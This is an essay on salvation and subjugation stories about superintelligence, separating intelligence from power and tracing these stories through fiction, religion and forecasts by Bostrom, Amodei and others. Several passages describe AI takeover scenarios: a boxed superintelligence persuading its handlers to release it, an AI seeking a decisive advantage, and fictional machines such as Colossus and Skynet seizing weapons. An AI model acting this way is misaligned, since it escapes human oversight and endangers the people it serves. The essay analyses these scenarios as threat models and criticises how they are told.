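# Popular stories about superintelligence, and the argument that intelligence is not omnipotence

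## What superintelligence means, and how intelligence differs from power

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. No known machine meets that description, but people have written about such machines since the 1960s. Most public talk about them follows one of two stories. In the salvation story, the machines cure disease, end war and poverty, and perhaps put off death indefinitely. In the subjugation story, humanity loses control of the machines, which then rule people, push them aside or kill them.

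The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells both stories in one short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He could think of hardly any problem, from poverty to ageing, that a superintelligence would not solve or help with. A paragraph later, he describes a superintelligence that turns the earth into paperclip factories because well-meaning programmers gave it the wrong goal. Both stories assume that a mind far enough above ours in intelligence gets more or less whatever it aims at. Whether that is true depends partly on facts about the world and partly on what people mean by intelligence.

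### Ultraintelligence, superintelligence and AGI

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) introduced the "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom later preferred the word "superintelligence", and in 2003 defined it as any intellect far ahead of the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not meet this definition because it was only good at chess. The scientific community has achieved things that no individual could, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and, as Bostrom remarks, nobody can hold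 a conversation with it.

The definition compares machines with people and sets no absolute standard. A machine could be far better than any meteorologist and still have no idea whether it will rain on a given day next year. (The definition also has nothing to do with the official American usage of "Super Intelligence", which, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports, has since September 2026 been the federal government's name for AI in general.)

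Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work at human level, a lower threshold than superintelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and proposes reserving "ultraintelligence" for systems that can also improve their own design. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects AGI as a useful term because machine abilities are uneven. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems yet miscount the letter r in "strawberry", so there is no clear date for AGI's arrival.

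The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take this further and deny that intelligence has a single scale. Giving a system one overall score requires listing the kinds of mental task, deciding how much each counts and adding up the results. Another list with other weights would be just as reasonable and could rank the same systems in a different order. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, it makes little sense to call a machine a thousand times smarter than a person, or to draw a graph of "intelligence" rising over time, because the vertical axis would not measure anything definite. Bostrom's definition is less affected, because a machine that beats the best people in practically every field comes out ahead whatever the weights. But they doubt that such a machine is the likely outcome, and expect systems that are far above us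 at some things and below us at others.

### The intelligence explosion

Good argued from his definition that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi restores this condition, which many later quotations leave out. The salvation and subjugation stories differ on whether the machine meets it.

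Good (1962) described the mechanism in more detail in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then reach the level of a human baby, and for a little more, the level of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Three years later, he made the more cautious forecast that somebody would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Both dates passed without such a machine, which is stronger evidence against Good's forecasting than against the mechanism he described.

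*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) contains what has become the standard version of the mechanism. In this version, a machine that is good enough at programming and easy enough to modify (a "seed AI") writes a smarter version of itself, which does the same, and each cycle is faster than the last. If the first cycle takes a year and every later cycle takes half as long as the one before it, any number of cycles fits into two years. Bostrom thought the whole process might take weeks or even hours, but he also allowed for a more gradual transition with several competing systems.

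The loop speeds up only if the machine's ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Whatever else the work requires, such as chips, electricity and test runs, must also keep pace. Such doubts are as old as the idea. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but an editor of the volume warned in a note directly below that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

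### One prisoner and five notions

Bostrom moves quickly from intellect to power. In his 2003 paper, he argues that a machine that thinks better than people could also invent better tools than theirs, that this might make it "unstoppably powerful", and that it might be able to bring about almost any outcome. The supporting evidence is that humans dominate the earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom draws the parallel with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. This is a good argument that intelligence matters enormously, but it does not show how much a single mind can do with intelligence alone.

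Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "intelligence" to mean the capacity to achieve goals in various environments by using information. The cleverest person who has ever lived would have a great deal of it, but it would do her almost no good in a locked cell with no tools and no visitors. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that a server holding a language model will fail at everything if left in the desert without electricity, and that it would be unfair to conclude from this that the model is stupid.

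Now a guard begins to pass paper, pencils and written questions through the hatch. Her intelligence stays the same, but her capability rises. Capability is what a person or system can do with the tasks and tools it receives. On paper she can work out proofs too long to keep in her head, and she can give the guard answers that nobody else could have given. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, mostly measure capability. Her power, the ability to change the world as she wants, has hardly increased, because nothing outside the cell will change unless the guard decides to act on one of her answers.

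Next she gets a telephone. She can ask people for facts, so her knowledge and capability grow, while her intelligence again stays the same. (*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) separates knowledge from intelligence on similar grounds, because someone can be intelligent but uneducated, or the reverse.) The telephone also gives her some real power for the first time, but each listener has to agree before anything happens. Money adds to her power, since she can now pay people who do not care about her reasons. Helpers add more power, and they also raise her capability because they can carry things, keep watch and run experiments. The prison governor may not be very intelligent, but has had power all along because he or she has keys and a staff.

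The prisoner is still neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Omniscience is knowing everything, including what will happen. Her callers can tell her what somebody has already found out, but not what nobody knows. Even omniscience would not be enough to free her, because knowing the combination of a lock on the far side of the door doesn't let her reach it. Omnipotence is the ability to do anything that is logically possible. An omnipotent prisoner could walk through a wall, since that involves no contradiction, but no amount of money or number of helpers will make her omnipotent. The dispute about AI mostly concerns a weaker idea, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis calls "virtual omnipotence", meaning that one has essentially no practical limit to what one can do, simply by being intelligent enough.

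Taking over the prison requires much less than that. She would need a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to overcome all opposition, and a few dozen helpers with keys might supply it. The subjugation story could therefore come true without anything close to omnipotence, so an objection that refutes only omnipotence does not refute the story.

If the woman in the bare cell became ten times as clever, assuming that phrase means something, the world outside would stay exactly as it was. If she had the telephone, the same change might let her talk a stranger into sending her the money. The returns to intelligence are what someone gains from more intelligence while everything else stays fixed. They are close to nothing in the cell and possibly very large with the telephone, so how much intelligence can do varies with the situation. Both popular stories require the returns to be high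 in the world as it is.

Bostrom's reply to the prison-cell example is that even a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer, with only a text link to the outside, might persuade its handlers to let it out, as a prisoner might talk a guard into fetching a telephone. The reply is serious because it makes intelligence a means of acquiring power, even if intelligence is not power itself. But it depends on the guard listening and being persuaded. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates three claims that are often made together. The first is that a highly capable agent would seek power, the second is that its capabilities would make it succeed, and the third is that its success would leave humanity disempowered. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

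Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the separation into a formula:

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *P* is effective power, *c* the relevant cognitive capabilities, *a* autonomy, *r* access to resources, *d* the authority that others have delegated, *k* coordination with other people and systems, and *η* the surroundings, including institutions and controls. Sienicki and Sienicki give *F* no particular form, so nobody can calculate with it, and it serves as a checklist. The telephone and the money raised the prisoner's *r*, and the helpers raised her *k*. If the governor let her sign orders, *d* would rise too. Similarly, a model that answers single questions gains effective power when engineers connect it to tools and memory and let it continue with less supervision, even though its internal parameters have not changed. Sienicki and Sienicki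 also point out that a fairly limited system can have large effects if it is very widely used or has a critical job, as in the governor's case.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the distinction between intelligence and power to support a much more reassuring view. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts, that capability and power should replace them, and that people and organisations will keep most of the control over advanced AI. The distinction shows that a capable machine need not be powerful. It does not show that people will keep denying such machines access to telephones and money, and they may have good commercial reasons to grant it.

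### Narratives, frames and their effects

A narrative, such as the salvation story or the subjugation story, is an account of events in order, with causes, characters and an ending. A frame is the selection and emphasis that conveys to an audience what an issue is about, who is responsible and what to do. For example, when a company releases a stronger model, a newspaper can frame the same facts about the model in different ways. It can present the release as part of a race between countries, so the issue is who leads, the government is responsible and the remedy is speed. It can also present the release as a hazard, so the issue is control, the company is responsible and the remedy is testing or delay.

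Stories about superintelligence carry unusual weight because the technology does not exist yet and nobody can inspect it. Investors pay now for a machine that may come later. Legislators who want rules in force before it arrives have to rely on descriptions of it, as do researchers choosing problems for the next decade. An essay published by O'Reilly compares the belief that AGI is near to a map that has shaped investment, government policy and economic expectations but may be wrong. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, the prospect of superintelligence drives a global race for AGI that many participants regard as inevitable, which makes the race hard to leave.

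Hope and fear both have this effect. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe a hopeful literature that treats AGI less as a technology than as a "Philosopher's Stone", a phrase they take from the investor Marc Andreessen. On the fearful side, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports more than 133,000 signatures on a statement by the non-profit Future of Life Institute calling for international action against uncontrolled development of superintelligence. It also notes that technology leaders and researchers have started to treat the matter as a national security issue. None of these works measures how much money or law the stories alone account for, and the commercial success of present systems must explain a good part of it.

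### AI in December 2026

Because of these present systems, the subject is no longer only fiction. AI models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2026 they helped prove mathematical results that had long been open. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so part of the loop that Good imagined is already running, though people are still involved. The released models still fall short of Bostrom's definition. Their abilities are uneven in the way that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe; in February 2026 the two philosophers still listed manual dexterity and reliable interpretation of everyday scenes among AI's weaknesses. People who agree on these facts disagree about what will follow. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson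 (2026) contrasts those who expect the end of work or of human life with Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet.

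## How fiction and religion shaped the two stories

People imagined thinking machines long before anyone could build one. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who speak, understand and serve him faithfully. In Greek legend he also made Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the coast of Crete and threw stones at invaders. Medieval rumours claimed that the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste had made a bronze head that could answer any question. These tales end badly, sometimes with a terrified layman destroying the head. Their moral, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), was that such power should not belong to mortals.

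### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two researchers who study stories about AI, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). According to Baker's *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (2024), they chose the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or counted as classic, and non-fiction such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They also checked whether their categories fitted much older tales of automata. Because they selected stories that large audiences had paid for or kept reading, the survey misses those that sold badly. Cave and Dihal claim to describe only the English-speaking West.

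*Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey of the British public by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, describes four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. The hopes build on one another. People want to stay alive and healthy (immortality), to spend that long life free of drudgery (ease), and to fill the spare time with whatever pleases them (gratification). Power over others (dominance) then protects this way of life from anyone who might spoil it.

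Someone who becomes immortal may no longer be recognisably human. In the film *Transcendence* (2014), a researcher's wife uploads his mind to a computer as he is dying. The system they create together makes repeated technical advances, but it also copies itself and grows until it has to be destroyed to save humanity.

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", a life of ease makes people obsolete. A single vast machine provides for everyone. People depend on it so completely that they worship it, and then it breaks down.

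The fear that goes with gratification is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. E. T. A. Hoffmann wrote about this as early as 1816, in "The Sandman". Nathanael neglects his fiancée for the beautiful Olimpia, who listens to his poems for hours and hardly says a word. When he learns that she is an automaton, he goes mad and kills himself.

The last pair is dominance and uprising. In an uprising, a people's own weapons turn on them, as an American military computer does in *The Terminator* (1984).

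Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear, because the same machine looks like a blessing while people direct it and a menace once they do not. Consistent with this, a study of more than 100,000 film subtitles, reported by the Royal Society, found that control and its loss come up often in films about AI. According to Dihal, the fear is hard to remove because a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those qualities would allow it to refuse.

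Dihal's argument works well for the uprising and less well for the other pairs. Forster's machine never disobeys its users, who lose control because they have forgotten how to live without it. Nathanael loses control of himself over the doll Olimpia. "Loss of control" can therefore mean that a machine disobeys or that people can no longer manage without it. People who tell the subjugation story usually mean disobedience, although dependence requires much less intelligence from the machine, and in Olimpia's case required none.

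### Where fictional machines get their power

In one of the earliest modern accounts of a machine takeover, machines gain supremacy mainly by serving people rather than through superior intelligence. In 1863, Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, sent *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the role of natural selection. His examples are watches and steam engines, and he expected their descendants to have a self-regulating power in place of intellect. In his account, people feed machines, repair them and build their successors, and every day more people spend their lives doing so.

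Butler thought we would eventually be to the machines what horses and dogs are to us. They would treat us kindly because they could not reproduce without us. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, our servitude had begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but Butler explains where the machines' power comes from more carefully than most of his successors.

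The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are artificial people made of organic matter, and a company sells them as cheap labour. None has a superior mind, but the factory makes so many that human workers become superfluous, and governments order more for their armies. Universities petition for limits on production, and the shareholders refuse. By the time the robots revolt, they already do the work and carry the weapons, and they leave only one human alive. They then discover that they cannot make more robots, because a human has burned the instructions.

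Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956) comes much closer to omnipotence. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* describes its central character as a supercomputer that long outlives humanity while it works on the ultimate question. The question is whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. People ask one computer after another over billions of years. Each computer designs a better successor, much as in Good's intelligence explosion, and replies that it does not have enough data. Asimov's machine lacks the information it needs for almost the whole story, however intelligent it becomes. It finds the answer only after the last star has gone out. It then says "Let there be light", and there is light. Asimov does not explain how knowing the method lets the machine apply it to a dead universe.

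In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the power has a more ordinary source, the US government. It gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles, so that human error can't start a war, and puts it in a fortress that nobody can enter. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and merges with it. When the two governments resist, it detonates warheads in their own silos. It then promises the world an end to famine, overpopulation and disease if people obey, combining the salvation story and the subjugation story in one broadcast. Colossus is good at guessing what its opponents will do, but it has the missiles and the fortress from its first day, so most of its advantage is what Sienicki and Sienicki would call delegated authority.

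Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, likewise runs a defence network, becomes self-aware, decides that humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. A character recounts all this in a few lines. The director, James Cameron, doesn't explain how Skynet then builds robot armies and a time machine among the ruins. Skynet sends its assassin back to 1984 because the human resistance has beaten it, though people remember it as unstoppable.

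The benevolent version is the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its AIs, called Minds, run the spaceships and giant habitats where about thirty trillion people live without scarcity. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* points out that no Mind ever harms a person. According to Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), ships and habitats belonging to several humanoid species broke away about nine thousand years earlier from their governments, which found ships harder to besiege than towns. The AIs cooperated with the people aboard, at first simply so that everyone would survive. The Minds' power is plausible because they operate the places where everybody lives.

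Banks is less convincing about the AIs' goodwill. Their designers made them want to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and in the novels this is enough to make them benevolent. Banks also doubted that an AI would ever fill the universe with copies of itself, because it would find the project boring. Bostrom's paperclip machine, which appeared nine years later, does not get bored. Even the Minds are not omniscient. They understand the laws of physics thoroughly but still have to travel to the next star system to find out what is there.

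*Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, fits neither pattern. Its title character is a superintelligent computer from a long line of Pentagon machines. According to *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, Golem stops helping people to win wars because it considers war and violence illogical. It gives lectures instead. Golem is far more intelligent than Colossus, yet it neither rescues humanity nor conquers it. Lem could imagine a superior mind with no wish to rule, so that wish is not part of the idea of superior intelligence, though we can't learn from a novel how often real systems would have it.

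In most of these works the machines get their power from people, who supply labour, armies, missiles or spaceships. Only Asimov's computer gains unlimited power by thinking, and Asimov does not explain how. A few famous examples cannot represent a whole genre, but they suggest that the objection to treating intelligence as omnipotence applies better to what people remember of these stories than to the stories themselves.

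### Why drama favours one robot with a will

In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on AI stories, attended by more than 150 experts. The resulting report criticises popular portrayals of AI for focusing too much on humanlike bodies, for their extremes of hope and fear, and for the narrow range of people who write them and appear in them.

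Some of this follows from the medium. A film needs something to show, and a robot played by an actor can threaten people, hesitate or fall in love. Audiences sympathise with the robots of the television series *Westworld* because they are watching human beings with human emotions. Stories also thrive on conflict, so an attractive utopia is very hard to write. Banks got round this by setting much of the action at the Culture's borders, among people who do not live in a utopia. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans, a storytelling device and remarks that there would be no story if they worked perfectly. She found it slightly terrifying that a long US Navy report had referred to them.

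The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge observed that it is hard to set stories in a world run by superhuman minds, because ordinary people could no longer understand much of what happened. An author cannot work out a plan that only a far greater mind could devise, but can easily write that the plan succeeded. This may be one reason fictional superintelligences seem to have so few practical problems.

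The successful pattern then continues because it makes money. The director Lana Wachowski complained that studios approve new films because of the success of old ones, and Terminator films have been coming out since 1984. According to the Royal Society, many British news outlets also illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator, since journalists in a hurry choose familiar images.

Stories about a single robot with a will of its own leave out most of what AI does in the world. Biased decisions, lost privacy and fragile digital infrastructure are hard to portray as a character. The stories also oversimplify AI's effects on work when they show only a robot taking somebody's job, because a new kind of business may do more to change an industry. They tend to omit companies, regulators and suppliers, and few films about superintelligence show delays such as a late delivery of chips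 or a drug trial in its third year.

The Royal Society report summarises expert discussions and does not claim to be a systematic review. One of its main objections, in 2018, was that many AI stories concern things "decades if not centuries away", and it warned that false fears could distract the public from present problems. This objection is weaker now, because AI has advanced so quickly that it is harder to dismiss a fear simply as premature. The report's history of nuclear power includes a more favourable view of fear, as some participants thought that frightening visions had helped to make safety part of the industry's culture.

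### Machines as friends, and intelligence as a title to rule

Japanese fiction also gives its machines bodies, but according to the Royal Society, it more often makes them friends or tools than servants or slaves. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, a giant robot from 1956, has no will and does what the person with the remote control tells it. People usually picture an intelligent machine as the Terminator in Britain and as Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, in Japan.

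The contrast is striking but a little unfair, because Doraemon comes from a children's comic and the Terminator from a violent film for adults. If R2-D2 from *Star Wars* represented Britain instead, the two countries would look more alike. The robot uprising also came from Čapek, who wrote in Czech, rather than from an English speaker. The examples do show that a robot in a story can have a humanlike body without rebelling. Cave and Dihal have since edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a volume on how different parts of the world see intelligent machines.

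Western suspicion of such machines goes back to a period of perhaps a thousand years when Latin Europe had lost the skill of making automata, which survived mostly in the Byzantine and Islamic worlds. Western Europeans therefore saw automata as foreign and regarded them with both wonder and distrust. The Royal Society report also connects the fear of a dominating AI with colonialism, whose defenders claimed that their superior intellect entitled them to rule other peoples. Anyone brought up on that claim might well expect a more intelligent machine to rule us. But the claim is a poor guide to how much intelligence can achieve, because the colonisers also had ships, guns and money.

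### Judgement day and eternal life

In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets into one machine and ask it whether there is a God. It replies, "There is now," and when a man reaches for the switch to turn it off, lightning from a cloudless sky kills him. Brown doesn't explain how the computer came to control lightning, and readers hardly notice because they are used to stories in which gods control it.

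Scholars of religion find the same inheritance in work meant as serious forecasting. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec and to Kurzweil. Both men predicted that computers would improve exponentially, match human intelligence and soon far surpass it. They also predicted that people could keep up only by merging with machines, and that the resulting society would spread across the universe.

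Robert Geraci argues that these forecasts borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation. Both divide reality in two, which Moravec and Kurzweil do by separating mind from body and software from hardware. Both express dissatisfaction with the present, which in the forecasts is dissatisfaction with brains that learn slowly and then die. Both describe a perfect new world that people enter in a new form, which in the forecasts they do by uploading their minds. The order of events is also similar, since Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem in Revelation, and technology creates a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life in the forecasts.

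In this scheme, superintelligence takes the place of the all-knowing being, and uploading provides eternal life. The moment when machines overtake us and humanity's fate is open corresponds to judgement day. This last parallel is weaker because Bostrom's paperclip machine, unlike a judge, acts without regard to what people deserve.

The religious reading applies to fear as well as hope. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, the anthropologist Beth Singler argues that anxiety is at the root of both. This would help explain why the same writers often tell both stories, as Bostrom did in a single paper. Another contributor to the symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali, objects that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

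Some critics go further and treat the resemblance as a reason to reject the forecasts. Heise's *The Sacred Cyborg* compares AI with the Christian apocalypse, which believers keep postponing, and finds in it ancient fantasies of immortality and mastery over slaves. The comparison has some merit, since Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine passed without one. But AI, unlike the Second Coming, has made partial progress that anyone can check.

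Where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", but that has not happened. The source of each forecast would have been a bad guide to whether it would come true.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories help the public reason about frightening scenarios, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider those that at first seem far-fetched. Good would probably have agreed. Geraci and Robinson mention in a note that he advised his readers to take science fiction seriously.

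The resemblance is still a reason to be suspicious of particular details. Moravec and Kurzweil had decades of measurements to support their expectation of faster computers. They had none for a mind that transforms the whole universe, and that part of the forecast would have felt familiar to anyone who knew the Book of Revelation.

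## The story in which superintelligence ends disease, conflict and death

Bostrom's 2003 paper already contains most of the argument for the salvation story. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would soon develop any technology that people can now foresee, including space travel, an end to ageing and disease, and a way to revive people whose bodies were frozen at death. He thought it could also use advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) to eliminate poverty and environmental destruction.

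In this story, disease, poverty and war persist because solutions are hard to find. Finding solutions is mental work, which a superintelligence does better and faster than people. It would therefore find the solutions, and the problems would disappear.

A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at mental work, but it is less certain that it would end disease, conflict and death. Research takes experiments and materials as well as thought, and some problems persist even though people already know how to solve them.

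The conclusion has a modest version, in which AI speeds up science, and a strong version, in which it solves all the great problems. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If AI helps a drug arrive two years early, that gives us little reason to think it could end war. Bostrom's remark that a superintelligence would solve nearly any problem, or at least help with it, covers both versions, but the claim that it would help is weak because existing resources such as libraries also help with most problems.

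### Disease

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the most detailed case. Amodei, a former biologist, runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work on its own for weeks, order materials and direct laboratory staff. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He does not think this would transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and other things, such as the speed of experiments, also limit progress.

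Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. These discoveries tend to come from a small number of researchers, often with little funding and years later than they could have. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds biology back, and that AI could supply enough talent to make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some cannot start until others have finished.

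His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on part of the bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known about this system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see how they could use it. But in the 1980s they had only noticed odd repeated stretches of DNA. Researchers first showed that these belonged to an immune system in 2007, and the editing technique followed about five years later. A genius reading the original data would have had little evidence of what the repeats did. The same few researchers may also keep succeeding partly because success brings them better laboratories.

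Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, cure most mental illness and prevent Alzheimer's disease, though perhaps not to repair damage Alzheimer's has already done. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more, and he notes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year. But that trend would achieve less than he suggests. Death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, which is longer than the century of ordinary progress he promises.

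Amodei has kept to the forecast since. In September 2026 he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, though the headline omits "help". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) describes a 42-minute video for investors in which he repeated the promise that November. This time he named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, with a timeline of less than ten years for all of them.

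EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay had a different goal for each of the four, and that its timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei thought that this was likely if current trends held for another year or two. The five to ten years would then end somewhere between 2032 and 2038, so "less than ten years" from November 2026 leaves out the slow end of his own range. Drug company executives and doctors replied that AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approval, according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

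Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes a larger promise than Amodei with less explanation. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), he recalls that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century. He now expects this to be possible "much sooner", but gives no date. The steps he mentions are modelling cells and proteins on computers, which researchers already do to design drugs, and involving patients more directly, which he thinks would speed up trials and help produce personalised treatments.

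### Ageing and death

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that "[h]uman aging and illness will be reversed" and that hunger and poverty would end (quoted in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, 2025). He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026).

Bostrom described two ways people could live indefinitely. Medicine at the molecular scale could stop and reverse ageing, or people could upload their minds to computers. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within the five to ten years he considers. He expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years. After that, medicine might extend people's lives by more than a year each year, and many people now alive could live as long as they wanted.

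Amodei bases the figure of 150 on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century of progress, compressed into a decade, would double it again. He concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different task. This concession is bigger than he makes it sound, because when a child who would have died at four lives to 80, average life expectancy rises but nobody has reached an age that was previously impossible. The longest life on record is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, although life expectancy has kept rising since.

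Amodei has better evidence from animals. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years, so living things in general are not limited to 80 or 120 years. But even if a treatment worked, doctors could not confirm within ten years that it had doubled anyone's lifespan. Amodei hopes for reliable measures of ageing that would make the long wait unnecessary.

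### Poverty

Bostrom's nanotechnology would end poverty by making almost everything cheap to produce. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a similar outcome with robots in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). If people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could dig up minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots. The world would become so much richer, so quickly, that governments could consider policies they could never afford before.

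Neither of them explains how the wealth would reach the poor. Amodei tries to, but he is less confident about this than about medicine, because an economy depends on what people are willing to do. He mentions corruption and weak institutions, and doubts that even a very capable AI could plan a whole economy. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

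He describes a "dream scenario" for incomes in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, perhaps with AI advising finance ministers, and half from new technology spreading by itself. The precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. At 20% a year, an economy grows about sixfold in ten years. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at about $2,000, would rise to roughly $12,000 if the population stayed the same, still far below the United States' current level of about $75,000.

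### War and natural catastrophe

The promise of peace is the least supported. Bostrom's list of future technologies includes weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". Such weapons could end a conflict, but they would do so by defeating one side.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy in the way he thinks it favours health, because it can help both sides in a conflict. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would keep advanced chips from its rivals, gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate. In 2026, he compared a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. This route to peace depends on a decisive advantage, and reaching it could be dangerous because a rival that sees it coming has a reason to act first.

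Zuckerberg rejects the idea that a superintelligence could settle human conflicts. He writes that no technology can serve everyone's opposing interests and values at once. He would instead give everyone a superintelligence so that people keep one another in check. In court, he argues, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now.

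Bostrom was more hopeful, because he thought a superintelligence would answer questions of ethics and policy better than people do, insofar as those questions have correct answers. Better thinking may settle a disagreement between two countries about who will suffer when one of them builds a dam, but if both want the same valley, there may be no correct answer.

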